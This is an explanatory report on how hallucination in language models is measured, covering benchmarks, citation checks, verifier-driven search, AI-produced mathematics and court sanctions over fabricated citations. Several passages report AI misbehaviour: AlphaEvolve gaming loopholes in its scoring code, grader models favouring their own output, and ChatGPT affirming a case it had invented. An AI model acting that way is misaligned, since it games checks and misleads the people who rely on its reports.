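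Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in September, 67 per cent, and an index of 43. The difference between the two figures implies that it answered about 24 per cent of the questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate was roughly 73 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent. Such a small model can store few of the facts in the test, so it almost certainly abstained on most of the questions.

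In October the company released version 1.1 and renamed the index the Net Score. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the new version drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones, and revises others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was still the most accurate, at 68 per cent. The lowest hallucination rates were 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

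Carbon's index and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent correctly and about 22 per cent wrongly. Carbon leads because it makes far fewer errors, even though it stores fewer facts or abstains more readily. This is good evidence that a model can store many facts and still abstain often when it lacks one. A year earlier, no model did both nearly as well.

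Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and the average difference was 0.2 points. The scores therefore show no sign that developers trained models to do well on the public questions.

The company also includes the test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10 per cent of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent. This prominent leaderboard therefore now gives some credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues recommended, though most of the ranking measures other abilities.

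### Long answers

A long answer can contain twenty true claims and one false one, so marking the whole answer right or wrong conveys little. Researchers split long answers into atomic claims, short statements that a grader can check separately. For example, "Ruth Pargeter is a retired surveyor who was born on 3 July" contains a true claim about her profession and a false one about her birthday. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, measures the share of these claims that a reference source supports.

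A widely used grader called SAFE checks the claims with web search:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and writes a new query in light of them. It does this five times.
3. The model judges whether the search results support the claim.

Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the extracts, not the full pages. If the evidence for a true claim is in a table or footnote, SAFE may mark the claim as unsupported. It may also accept a false claim because an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it. These problems matter little for well-known subjects but a good deal for technical ones.

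The score also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. If 1 per cent of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of its 50-claim answers will contain at least one falsehood. Kalai and colleagues would count each of those answers as a hallucination, so the same output has a rate of 1 per cent by claim and about 40 per cent by answer.

Scoring models by the share of their claims that are true also rewards them for writing less and keeping to facts they are likely to get right. Tests therefore often measure recall as well, which is how much of the relevant information an answer includes.

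### Faithfulness to a document

Other tests put a document in the prompt and check whether the model's answer keeps to it. Vectara, which makes document-search software, has run such a leaderboard since 2023. Eventually so many models scored near the top that the leaderboard no longer separated them well, and the company replaced the documents with a harder set.

The original leaderboard graded responses with a specialised detection model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which instead uses a general language model to grade each response, guided by hallucinations that people have labelled. FaithJudge covers summaries, answers to questions about a document, and text written from tables of data.

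These tests can't detect an error in the document itself. Fan and colleagues also object that the tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions, because it must leave out facts from its training when the instructions restrict it to the document. This objection applies to true additions, such as the background facts that BBC journalists put in their summaries. It applies less to invented names and dates, which would be wrong under any instructions.

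In some professional work, a single made-up claim can ruin the whole document. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Models complete 120 tasks, such as drafting memos. Work that meets every other requirement still receives no credit if it contains a material claim that the case documents don't support.

### Conversations with checked citations

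HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, instructs models to cite sources in every answer and then checks those sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

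The grader looks up each cited source and, when it can, reads the full text, including PDF files. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a response cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because the benchmark requires answers that stay the same over time.

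Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader instead looks for references to software packages, functions or settings that don't exist. The grader counts the whole response as a hallucination if it contains even one.

The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
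|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The test measures whether the cited paper supports a claim, so a true claim attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination. A rate of 60 per cent therefore does not mean that 60 per cent of Opus 4.5's claims were false. The average also combines shares of claims in three fields with shares of whole responses in programming. The test is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often a user will read something false.

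The grader also keeps only claims that come with a reference, so an invented detail without a citation would not affect the score.

In the three fields with citations, errors accumulated over the conversation. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later, as the models built on their own earlier text. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, probably because users' requests narrow from building a program to repairing a particular function.

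In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure subjects and invented ones. The obscure subjects included works by little-known artists and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain when the artwork or paper did not exist, and more likely to give a wrong answer when it was real but obscure. We would expect this if a familiar name suppresses a refusal, as Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A test made up only of nonexistent things would therefore make models look more reliable than they are.

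### What search fixes

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Search greatly reduced citations of sources that don't exist. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. But even with search, 29.5 per cent of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's lacked support in the source they cited.

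Fan and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 partly because it cited sources that were easier to access. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which were available mainly as PDF files that the models could not open from a link. Opus 4.5 more often cited encyclopaedic pages, which it could read. Those pages also make claims easier for a reader to check, but they may be a poor substitute when someone needs the original research.

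Search removes most errors on short questions because a single page usually contains the answer. A long answer about a research paper requires the model to find the paper, which is now the easy part, and then to read it and describe it accurately.

### Invented references

Studies seem to give different estimates of how often models still invent references. In a biomedical study from September 2026, Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, without web search, for the references missing from 69 passages. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four bibliographic databases. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent were fabricated.

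Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for Ministral 3B, a small model that produced no reference with both a matching title and a working identifier. The Opus 4.8 figure depends on how we treat abstentions, because the model declined to answer 52.1 per cent of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 per cent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0 per cent, so it was the more reliable of the two when it answered.

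Queen and Zou (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was a 2023 experiment in which Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation.

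Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, along with 21 of the other 49, but an expired finding can still partly hold. They fit a trend to the results by release date and call a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remains in September 2026. If the effect is the share of fake citations, a share of up to 11 per cent would qualify. Individual models can also remain much worse than the trend, and they note that some still invent citations.

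Several differences in design help explain the gap. A model writing a literature review can choose what to cite, so it can keep to famous works that it has stored many times. The biomedical passages required a reference for one particular statement. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication, so there was no real paper behind it for the model to recall. The model could still have cited a real paper on the subject or declined to give a reference.

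Which models were tested probably matters more. The biomedical study included several small models and some from as early as March 2023, while Queen and Zou's conclusion is about the latest models in a trend of improvement. Evidence on GPT-5.5 supports this explanation. In the biomedical study, it gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8 per cent of responses. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, had the same model choose 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, also without search. They could verify 78.3 or 84.8 per cent of the references, depending on how much the model reasoned first.

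The two studies used different rules for what counted as a match, but their figures are close enough to suggest that free choice accounts for only part of the gap. In the biomedical study, even the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of their responses.

HalluHard's scores are for models from 2025. Queen and Zou also class hallucination on niche subjects and invented software packages as weakened, meaning that the effects are smaller in newer models but have not disappeared. The best current models would therefore probably do better on HalluHard than Opus 4.5 did but still make some errors.

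A cited paper can exist but not support the statement it is cited for. Topaz and colleagues did not check for this error, and Mobini and colleagues checked only whether the papers existed. The HalluHard results suggest that this error is now more common than citing papers that don't exist.

### The effect of reasoning effort

Developers often let users set how much a model reasons before it answers. Mobini and colleagues compared a low and a high setting on the same 1,000 papers. At high effort, the share of references they could verify rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4 to 6.8 per cent. Verification improved in every academic field, by between 1.8 and 12.0 points. (A missing match does not prove that a reference is invented, since the databases are incomplete.)

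The model cannot look anything up while it reasons, so the improvement must come from better use of what it has stored. It may reject candidates it recalls poorly or choose better-known works. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Mobini and colleagues also studied the summaries GPT-5.5 gives of its reasoning. At high effort, the summaries more often mentioned uncertainty and the need to check authors and titles. But at a given setting, papers with more cautious summaries did not have more reliable references.

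The two settings also produced quite different lists. On average, only about a third of the references in a low-effort list were both verified and repeated at high effort. Most of the references in both lists were real, so semantic entropy would probably produce false positives here, as it can with any request that has many right answers.

On HalluHard, some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but more reasoning did not help consistently. Its hallucination rate on legal cases was 46.4 per cent with no reasoning, 28.8 at low effort, 33.5 at medium and 25.7 at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 per cent at all three settings tested. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than the version that answers directly.

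One reason may be that models write longer answers when they reason more. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, and each additional detail could be wrong. The benefit may be clearer in the study by Mobini and colleagues because a list of 20 references has a fixed length, so extra reasoning can't add errors by making the answer longer.

### Wrong keys and wrong graders

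Errors in a test's answer key cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, which especially affects the hallucination rate. If 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every answer will score 97 right and 3 wrong out of 100. Its accuracy is 97 per cent and its index is 94, but its hallucination rate is 100 per cent, because it answered all 3 of the questions it was marked wrong on rather than declining.

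Faulty answer keys therefore matter more as models improve. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply about five wrong answers per 100 questions. If 3 per cent of the keys were wrong, as in SimpleQA, they could account for nearly two of those five. Nobody has published an estimate of the share of faulty keys in AA-Omniscience, though version 1.1 should have removed some of them.

Repeating a test doesn't correct errors in its answer key. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) includes a set of 25 questions about long documents. In November 2026 the company corrected the keys for two of them, or 8 per cent of the set, and updated the grading model. It also increased the number of attempts at each question from 10 to 25, which narrowed the margin of error from 4.7 to 2.6 points. That margin reflects only chance variation in the models' answers, whereas a wrong key affects the marking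 of all 25 attempts in the same way.

Grading models also make mistakes. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten HalluHard responses, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of judgments about whether a source supported a claim. The automatic grader agreed with the students' joint verdict on 87.9 per cent, and SAFE agreed with it on 81.8 per cent.

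An error rate of 12 per cent is large compared with a hallucination rate of 30 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from about 18 per cent, if all the grader's mistakes were false alarms, to 42 per cent, if they were all missed hallucinations. The mistakes probably cancel out in part, and they distort comparisons between models less if the grader treats all models alike. It may not, because GPT-5-mini graded the HalluHard responses, including its own, and Queen and Zou found that models' tendency to favour their own output has become stronger since researchers first reported it.

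### Labelled conjectures

None of these scores gives credit for labelling an answer as a guess. Suppose two assistants each answer 65 of 100 questions correctly and 21 wrongly, and abstain on 14. One states all its answers as fact. The other labels 31 of them as guesses, including all 21 that are wrong. A grader that only compares the answers with a key gives both assistants an index of 44 and a hallucination rate of 60 per cent. But a reader could rely on the second assistant's 55 unlabelled answers and would know to check the other 31.

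The second assistant would score 11 points higher on the index if it withheld its 31 guesses, because 21 of them are wrong and ten are right. Abstaining would suit a user who wants only established facts, but a user who can check the guesses would lose ten correct answers. Artificial Analysis limits its own rule in a similar way. The company holds that a model should never make up factual information, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software.

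## When unverified content is useful

A guess at Ruth Pargeter's birthday is of little use even to someone who can check it, because anyone who can look up the date doesn't need the guess. Many other problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Most people can verify a completed sudoku in a minute but need much longer to complete one. For problems like this, a model can be useful even if it generates thousands of candidates and nearly all of them are wrong, as long as a verifier picks out the few that work. The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a person who looks up the source.

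People who defend a model's inventions as exploration rely on this difference. Their case depends on how good the verifiers are and on what the searches have found.

### Programs that a model proposes and a computer scores

Google DeepMind published an early example, FunSearch, in December 2023. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. The points are the 6,561 possible lists of eight numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2, and mathematicians treat them as points in an eight-dimensional space. Three different points lie on a line if their numbers add up to 0, 3 or 6 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set.

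FunSearch did not ask its language model for a cap set. A program written by people went through the points in order and added each one that did not complete a line. The model wrote only the short function that decided the order. The search repeated three steps roughly a million times:

1. Put two of the best functions so far into a prompt, in order of their scores.
2. Have the model write a new version.
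3. Run the new version, discard it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise record the size of the cap set it produces.

The search found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check the result by confirming that the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs is not in the set. This takes less than a second and doesn't require trusting the model or understanding the function it wrote.

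AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to whole programs of up to several hundred lines. It uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In one case it searched for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, and anyone can check it by expanding the formulas. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. Google also uses a program that AlphaEvolve produced to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

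The rejected candidates were probably not hallucinations. A function that puts points in order is not a statement about the actual world, so it can't be a plausible falsehood unless the output also includes a claim that the function beats the record. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, described the scoring program as a guard against confabulation. Their result is good evidence that a model's proposals can be useful before anything supports them, but not that false statements are useful.

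### How strict a verifier has to be

Suppose a model generates 10,000 candidates and 1 in 1,000 is good, so 10 are good and 9,990 are bad. A verifier accepts all the good ones but also passes 1 per cent of the bad. It accepts about 110 candidates, and only 9 per cent of them are good. If the verifier instead passes 1 bad candidate in 100,000, it accepts 0.1 bad ones on average, and 99 per cent of the candidates it accepts are good.

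In general,

share of accepted candidates that are good = b·k / (b·k + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of candidates that are good, k is the share of good ones that the verifier keeps, and f is the share of bad ones that it passes. The table assumes that the verifier keeps every good candidate (k = 1).

| Good candidates in 10,000 | Bad ones the verifier passes | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Good share of those accepted |
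|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |

Rejecting good candidates reduces reliability much less than accepting bad ones does. If the strictest verifier in the table rejected half the good candidates, 98 per cent of those it accepted would still be good.

A weak verifier can still be useful as a first filter, since it leaves 110 candidates for a person to examine instead of 10,000. A second filter that passes 1 per cent of the remaining bad candidates would raise the share of good ones from 9 to 91 per cent. But this works only if the two filters make different mistakes, and a second copy of the same model might accept the same bad candidates as the first.

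The last row of the table has a much better generator and the weakest verifier. Errors are a drawback of the search, so a model that makes fewer is more useful if it still produces the good candidates.

The formula also treats f as fixed, which is too optimistic when the search can learn from its scores. A program that keeps high-scoring candidates will also keep those that exploit flaws in the scoring. Terence Tao and three colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025 and found that it sometimes raised its score through loopholes in the scoring code, which they then had to rewrite.

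Checking also takes time. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, someone or something has to check about 1,000 candidates to find each good one. For cap sets, the computing time is trivial. The students who checked citations for Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes per claim, and at that rate 1,000 checks would take about 83 hours. If an expert needed ten hours to referee a proof, 1,000 proofs would take 10,000 hours.

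### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the unreleased model that produced them only as an internal frontier model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems posed at about 4,000, so the model made progress on about 9 per cent. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which people can often check by examining a single object, such as a cap set. Most of the others are general proofs, so a checker has to follow the whole argument.

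Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI produced most of the results with one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each problem with progress. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but it excludes the cost of checking.

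Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Fourteen more needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. But the dependence between manuscripts is itself a risk, because one mistake can spoil several results if people build on unverified content. One of the most important manuscripts, which settles whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release.

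Even so, the release looks nothing like the output of a generator that is wrong 999 times in 1,000. More than half the manuscripts came without a computer-checkable proof, yet by mid-November still only three had been withdrawn. The model may rarely complete a wrong proof, or the model or OpenAI may have discarded many wrong ones before the release. Outsiders can't tell which. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had not said how the model produced the proofs or whether the process included a proof checker. OpenAI supplied prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

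Marcus also suspects that the success may not extend to fields where answers are harder to verify. The release can't settle that, because readers can check a mathematical proof by reasoning alone, but establishing Pargeter's birthday or the effect of a drug requires evidence from the world.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he has no doubt that some uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. This is a reasonable expectation about mathematics in general, but it means that much of the value depends on people understanding the results, not only on the results being correct.

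### What a checked proof establishes

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included Lean code. Lean is close to the ideal verifier in the table because it passes hardly any faulty proofs, although its developers had to fix a bug in the checker in 2026.

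A successful check establishes the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A short version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass. Accidentally stating something easier than the theorem is more dangerous, because a valid proof will pass and readers may believe that the model has proved the theorem itself.

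For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from later in the paper. Xena has no reason to think the other files don't match their papers, but as of November nobody had checked systematically.

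Sometimes even the statement is long. Axiom, an AI company, has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A reader must go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the code states the right theorem. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted the memory of the writer's computer, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

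Formal proofs save experts a great deal of work by letting them read only the statement and its definitions instead of the whole argument. In February 2026 OpenAI's model attempted ten research problems written by specialists, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that proofs of such problems are hard to verify without expert review. In August the company announced ten further results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000, and the same model then wrote a formal proof of each in Lean.

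### Experiments on whether falsehood helps

Some researchers go further and argue that hallucination itself improves a model's work. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites "hallucinated" proteins as an example and attributes them to language models, but they came from a different kind of network. In 2021 Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues used trRosetta, which predicts the distances between parts of a protein from its amino acid sequence. They started with random sequences, which gave blurred predictions, then changed one amino acid at a time and mostly kept changes that made the predictions sharper.

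Bacteria produced 129 of the resulting proteins, and 27 of those (21 per cent) formed stable molecules with the expected kind of folding. The team determined the structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions. This is an impressive result for generating designs and then checking them, but a sequence of amino acids is a design, not a factual claim. "Hallucination" here has the older, positive sense from computer vision. The proteins are comparable to FunSearch's functions and have little in common with a birthday invented by a language model.

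Shuzhou Yuan and colleagues tested false statements more directly in 2025. They gave seven language models the text strings that chemists use to encode molecules and asked for descriptions in ordinary language. The descriptions contained many errors. The researchers then added a description to the prompt and asked models to classify the molecules in five drug discovery tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC was 18.35 per cent higher with a description than without one. Descriptions by GPT-4o gave the most consistent gains across models.

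Besides introducing false statements, a description lengthens the prompt, names parts of the molecule that the model may not have recognised in the code, and probably includes some correct statements. The researchers also compared these descriptions with reference descriptions from a specialised chemistry model, but the two sets differ in length, style and content as well as accuracy. In a cleaner experiment, a chemist would correct the errors in each description and leave the rest unchanged. If the corrected descriptions helped as much, the errors contributed nothing. A second control could use an equally long description of another molecule, to test whether any chemical prose would have the same effect.

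Peiqi Sui and colleagues argued in 2024 that confabulation has some of the value that people get from telling stories. In collections of chatbot replies that earlier researchers had labelled as hallucinated or not, they found that the hallucinated replies were more coherent and more like stories. However, some of this correlation comes from the labels, because these collections mostly use the prompt definition. For example, if a reply about pizza adds a remark about a grandmother's kitchen that the supplied document doesn't mention, it counts as hallucinated, and the same remark makes it more like a story. The study also did not test whether the stories helped anyone to do anything.

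Yang and colleagues tried to separate useful hallucinations from harmful ones. Their test, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks, such as proposing a new method of diagnosis, across ten scientific fields. Six models answered each task ten times, with each answer limited to 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Other language models rated the answers from 1 to 5, and people checked the resulting classifications. An answer counted as an "intelligent" hallucination if it scored at least 4 for both originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. It counted as "defective" if it contained factual errors, faulty logic or serious violations of scientific principles.

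The table compares a strict prompt, which demanded accuracy, with a relaxed one, which encouraged new ideas.

| Model | Intelligent, strict → relaxed | Defective, strict → relaxed | Average feasibility, strict → relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% → 71.1% | 1.2% → 0.3% | 3.75 → 3.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% → 22.2% | 3.2% → 2.1% | 3.82 → 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% → 18.6% | 1.3% → 0.5% | 3.86 → 3.73 |
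| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0% → 10.4% | 1.7% → 1.2% | 3.76 → 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% → 6.3% | 8.7% → 4.5% | 3.65 → 3.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 3.73 → 3.71 |

In all six models, the relaxed prompt produced more answers that raters considered original and valuable, and fewer answers with errors. If errors produced the originality, we would expect the two to rise together. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to reduce harmful hallucination while keeping the useful kind.

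But their definition doesn't require an "intelligent" hallucination to be false. A sound and original proposal for a battery would qualify, and most people would call that a good idea. The experiment therefore supports asking for new ideas and, if anything, counts against the value of error. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4, by contrast, made both kinds of answer rarer in all five models the researchers tested, which suggests that more varied sampling produces more good ideas and more bad ones.

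The verifier is also weak, because language models scored the value of short proposals that nobody built or tested. The raters' average feasibility scores fell for every model under the relaxed prompt, so some of the additional "intelligent" answers may sound good but not work.

### Creativity as directed search

In *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown, who studies creative technology at the University of New South Wales, rejects the idea that being wrong has anything to do with creativity. He describes creative work as a search that both generates ideas and evaluates them. The search is blind, because nobody knows the solution in advance, but it isn't random, and he compares it to a radar sweeping systematically in every direction. When people brainstorm, they put off judging ideas so that they don't dismiss good ones too early, but they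 do judge them later. They can also imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact.

Bown considered GPT-4 a good generator that left the final evaluation to its user. This can be dangerous when the user is a poor judge. For example, a supermarket's recipe app recommended an "aromatic water mix" as a refreshing drink, though it would have produced chlorine gas. A customer who knew no chemistry would not have recognized the danger before making it.

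The objection succeeds against the claim that falsehood is useful, and the experiments above give no good reason to resist it. Supporters of exploration can accept it without giving up much. They need a model that is free to go beyond its evidence, because a system that could propose only functions already known to work would never have found the cap set of 512 points. Nobody could have removed the failures in advance without knowing which functions would fail. Failed candidates can help too, since a mediocre function in FunSearch's prompt may contain the idea for a better one. (Whether training a model not to hallucinate also makes it less inventive is a separate question.)

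FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also have the evaluation that Bown found missing from GPT-4, although people had to write the scoring code. In fiction, the writer still evaluates the output. Someone using a branching tool like Reynolds and McDonell's rejects most of the branches and keeps the ones that suit the story, judging by their own taste. When they reject a branch, they lose only the time spent reading it.

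### Court filings that nobody checked

A search needs only one good candidate, and the failures do no harm once the verifier has rejected them. In a legal brief, one invented case can discredit all the real ones. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would be excellent for a search, but a brief with 20 of its citations would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one invented case, assuming the errors are independent.

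In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases, one of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. The passenger's lawyers then filed what they presented as the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. The lawyer had used the generator to verify its own output, so its answer gave him almost no new evidence.

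Looking up a case to confirm that it exists is not always enough to verify a citation. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier decisions were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his own draft and had not read the result before filing it. Most of the cited cases existed, so anyone who checked only that would have accepted most of the citations. Fan and colleagues found a similar problem in models with search, which often cite real sources that don't support the claim.

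Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI tools. It contained more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025, and that autumn he was adding two or three a day. Many involve people who represent themselves and may have no access to a legal database. The count doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain inventions, because nobody knows how many such filings there are, and the database includes only cases in which the court noticed the invention.

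These failures have little to do with how hard the citations are to check. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each could look up and read the relevant passages for all 20 in under two hours.

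## Whether invention can be removed without losing range

Checking can remove false content after a model has produced it, but developers would prefer a model that produced none. Several mathematical arguments suggest that no such model can exist, or that it would inevitably lose much of its valid output. Experiments on existing models have had more mixed results.

### A proof that every model errs

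*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. (This is not the Xu who argued from an open world.) The paper represents the world as a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. It defines a model as any computer program that always finishes and returns an output. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

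The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Number all the models, treating each stage of training as a separate model, and number all the inputs. Then pick a correct output for input 0 that differs from model 0's output, a correct output for input 1 that differs from model 1's, and so on. With three models and three inputs, the table might look like this:

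| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | A | C | B |
| Model 1 | B | B | A |
| Model 2 | A | C | C |
| Correct output | B | C | A |

Every model is wrong on the input that shares its number. If the correct output for each input is instead defined to differ from the outputs of all models with that number or a lower one, then model 2, for example, is wrong on input 2 and on every later input.

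The mathematics is sound, but f is defined only to differ from the models on the list, and nothing in the proof connects it with the actual world. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator that gets every sum right still hallucinates, because there is some function it doesn't compute.

The proof also contains no probabilities, so it gives no rate of error. A model that was wrong only on inputs 1, 10, 100 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only seven in the first million inputs. How many errors users see depends on what they ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the inevitability result but argues that the errors can be made rare enough to ignore.

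A narrower conclusion still holds. Xu and colleagues are concerned with models that people use as general problem solvers, and some problems need more computation than any model can use for an answer. A model that has to answer every problem will get some wrong.

### Abstention as a way out

Kalai and colleagues reply that a system without hallucinations is easy to build. It would use a database to answer stored questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator to do arithmetic, and it would respond "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a calibrated base model must make errors.

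The two sides disagree about what counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid response. Xu and colleagues accept only the output of f, so by their definition the database system hallucinates on almost every input. Kalai and colleagues' usage is closer to what users complain about, since admitting ignorance doesn't mislead anyone.

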